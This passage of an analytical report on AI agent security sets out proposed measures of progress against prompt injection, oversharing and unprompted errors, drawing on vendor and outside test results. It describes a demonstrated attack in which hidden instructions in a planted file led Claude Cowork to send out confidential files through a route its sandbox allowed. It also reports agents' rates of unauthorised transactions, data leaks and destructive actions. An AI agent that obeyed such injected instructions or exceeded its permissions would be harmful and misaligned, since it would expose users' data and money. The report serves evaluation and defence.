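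The Gray Swan results are better evidence because the attacks came from outside. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. Astra's 8.5% isn't directly comparable with the 2.0% that Anthropic reports for Opus 5, because OpenAI used 1,810 attacks and Anthropic used 1,130. Sol's rate was 27.0% on the larger set but 20.0% on the smaller one. Astra was also tested with safeguards on, unlike Opus 5. Opus 5 is probably more robust, but nobody can tell from these figures by how much.

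Meta usefully admits that its figures describe the bare model, and tells developers to add strict lists of permitted tools and to isolate the agent's workspace. Google has published a good explanation of how it measures risk, so lack of a method can't be why the rates for Gemini 3 are missing. A shared test would help buyers more than longer system cards. It would need to use the same attacks and number of attempts for every company, and to cover both the bare model and the product.

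### Eight signs of progress

According to VentureBeat, Anthropic has published a list of conditions under which its conclusions about the risk of sabotage by its models would no longer hold. VentureBeat suggests that buyers ask every agent vendor for a similar list. The same idea applies to the whole field, because a claim of progress is hard to test unless someone says in advance what would count against it.

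Researchers support several of the criteria below. Zou and CAISI call for testing against attackers who adapt, and Xiang and colleagues want benchmarks that combine such attackers with tasks in which the plan has to change. The remaining criteria and all the results in the last column are a synthesis of the evidence, not a published standard.

| Sign of progress | What to measure | State in December 2026 | What would count against it |
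|---|---|---|---|
| Injections rarely work | Scenarios that independent, adaptive attackers break, with at least 100 attempts at each | Low rates in vendors' tests, but outsiders broke all 13 models in the Gray Swan competition | Outsiders break many scenarios of a kind that a vendor scored at zero |
| Guarantees survive attack | Harm done by attackers who know the rules | CaMeL and Progent held up well against fairly weak adaptive attackers | New wording gets a forbidden action past a correctly configured monitor |
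| Protected agents stay useful | Tasks completed when plans have to change | 0% for CaMeL and 6.7% for Progent on AgentDyn, against 53.3% with no defence | Completion rises only because developers loosen the rules |
| Secure designs are on by default | Share of sessions in popular products that run under fixed limits | No published count, and some sandboxes are off by default | Vendors add limits that few people switch on |
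| Agents overshare less | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs | 46% to 98% for six leading set-ups on AgentCIScope's deliberately hard tasks | Agents protect card numbers better but still pass on personal details |
| Severe unprompted errors become rare | Serious errors per task, sorted by size of loss | 3.0% for Astra in OpenAI's hard workplace tests, with no good figure for daily use | The average falls while the worst losses grow |
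| Incidents fall | Incidents per million tasks, under mandatory reporting | Nobody publishes both numbers | The rate keeps rising after companies have got used to reporting |
| Sellers or insurers cover losses | Refunds and policies that include hijacked agents | Liability caps and new insurance exclusions | Exclusions spread and insurers offer no replacement |

The attackers' independence matters more than any particular threshold in the first row. A group with no stake in the result should choose the scenarios and know which defence it faces. It should also report how the count of broken scenarios grows with the number of attempts. If that count is still rising at 100 attempts, the final figure mostly reflects when the testers stopped. Anthropic's planned bounty programme for Opus 5 would be a step in this direction.

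Measures of progress on guarantees should count harm as well as broken rules. VentureBeat describes an attack on Claude Cowork that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated days after the product's launch. A user had given Cowork access to a folder of confidential files, where an attacker had planted a document containing hidden instructions. Cowork's sandbox restricted where data could go but allowed connections to Anthropic's own service, and Cowork followed the instructions to send the files out by that route. A test that counted only forbidden connections would have counted this as a successful defence.

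Usefulness and security must be measured in the same run. Otherwise, a vendor could quote the completion rate of a permissive version and the attack success rate of a strict one. The same report should also include the number of approval requests, as Narisetty and colleagues suggest. Progress on the third row would be most convincing if a design kept its guarantee and completed nearly as many changing tasks as an undefended agent, on a benchmark built by neither the design's inventors nor their rivals.

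### Mistakes and leaks without an attacker

OpenAI's workplace tests are a good start on measuring severe errors because they separate different kinds of harm. Agents work in simulated email, sales and project-management software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions that invite mistakes. Every task can still be completed safely. By default, the agent also receives a policy that says when to stop and ask for the user's approval. These are some of the error rates:

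| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy greatly reduced Sol's unauthorised transactions but did not reduce Astra's data leaks, which became its most common error of the kinds OpenAI lists. This would make sense if the agent doesn't classify a leak as something that needs approval. An agent can usually identify a purchase before making it, but it may treat an extra paragraph about a customer as part of a thorough answer. A falling overall error rate could therefore hide a privacy problem that has hardly changed, which is a reason to keep oversharing as a separate criterion.

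These rates come from tasks that OpenAI designed to be difficult, so they don't show how often Astra makes such mistakes in ordinary work. OpenAI also ran a more realistic comparison, simulating Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol did, although OpenAI's programmers may not use agents the way an accounts department does.

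### Counting what happens in use

An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the number of tasks. Security advisories and news reports give a rough count of incidents, but almost nobody publishes the number of tasks. If incidents double while agents do ten times as much work, each task has become safer, even though the news will look worse. Hijackings, privacy leaks and unprompted errors would also need separate rates, since a fall in one could hide a rise in another.

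Mandatory reporting would probably raise incident counts at first, because companies would start to record incidents they now miss or keep quiet about. A rise in the first year or two would be weak evidence that agents were getting more dangerous. It would help to record who first noticed each incident. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about the Hugging Face break-in only after the victim had disclosed it. If operators began to find most incidents before the victims did, a low count would be easier to believe.

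The EU's reporting duty for exploited vulnerabilities covers part of this. It doesn't require companies to report how many tasks their agents complete, and it probably wouldn't cover cases where an agent shares too much information with the right recipient, since those probably wouldn't count as exploited vulnerabilities.

Accepting liability is the hardest of these signs to fake. A company can easily choose a flattering benchmark, but if it promises to refund every payment that a planted instruction causes, it loses money when its defences fail. Buyers would have to read the conditions, because a promise with a $100 cap, or one that requires the customer to prove what the model read, would be very weak evidence. Lower insurance premiums for agents with fixed limits would be better evidence than a refund promise, because the insurer would be risking its own money on another company's product.
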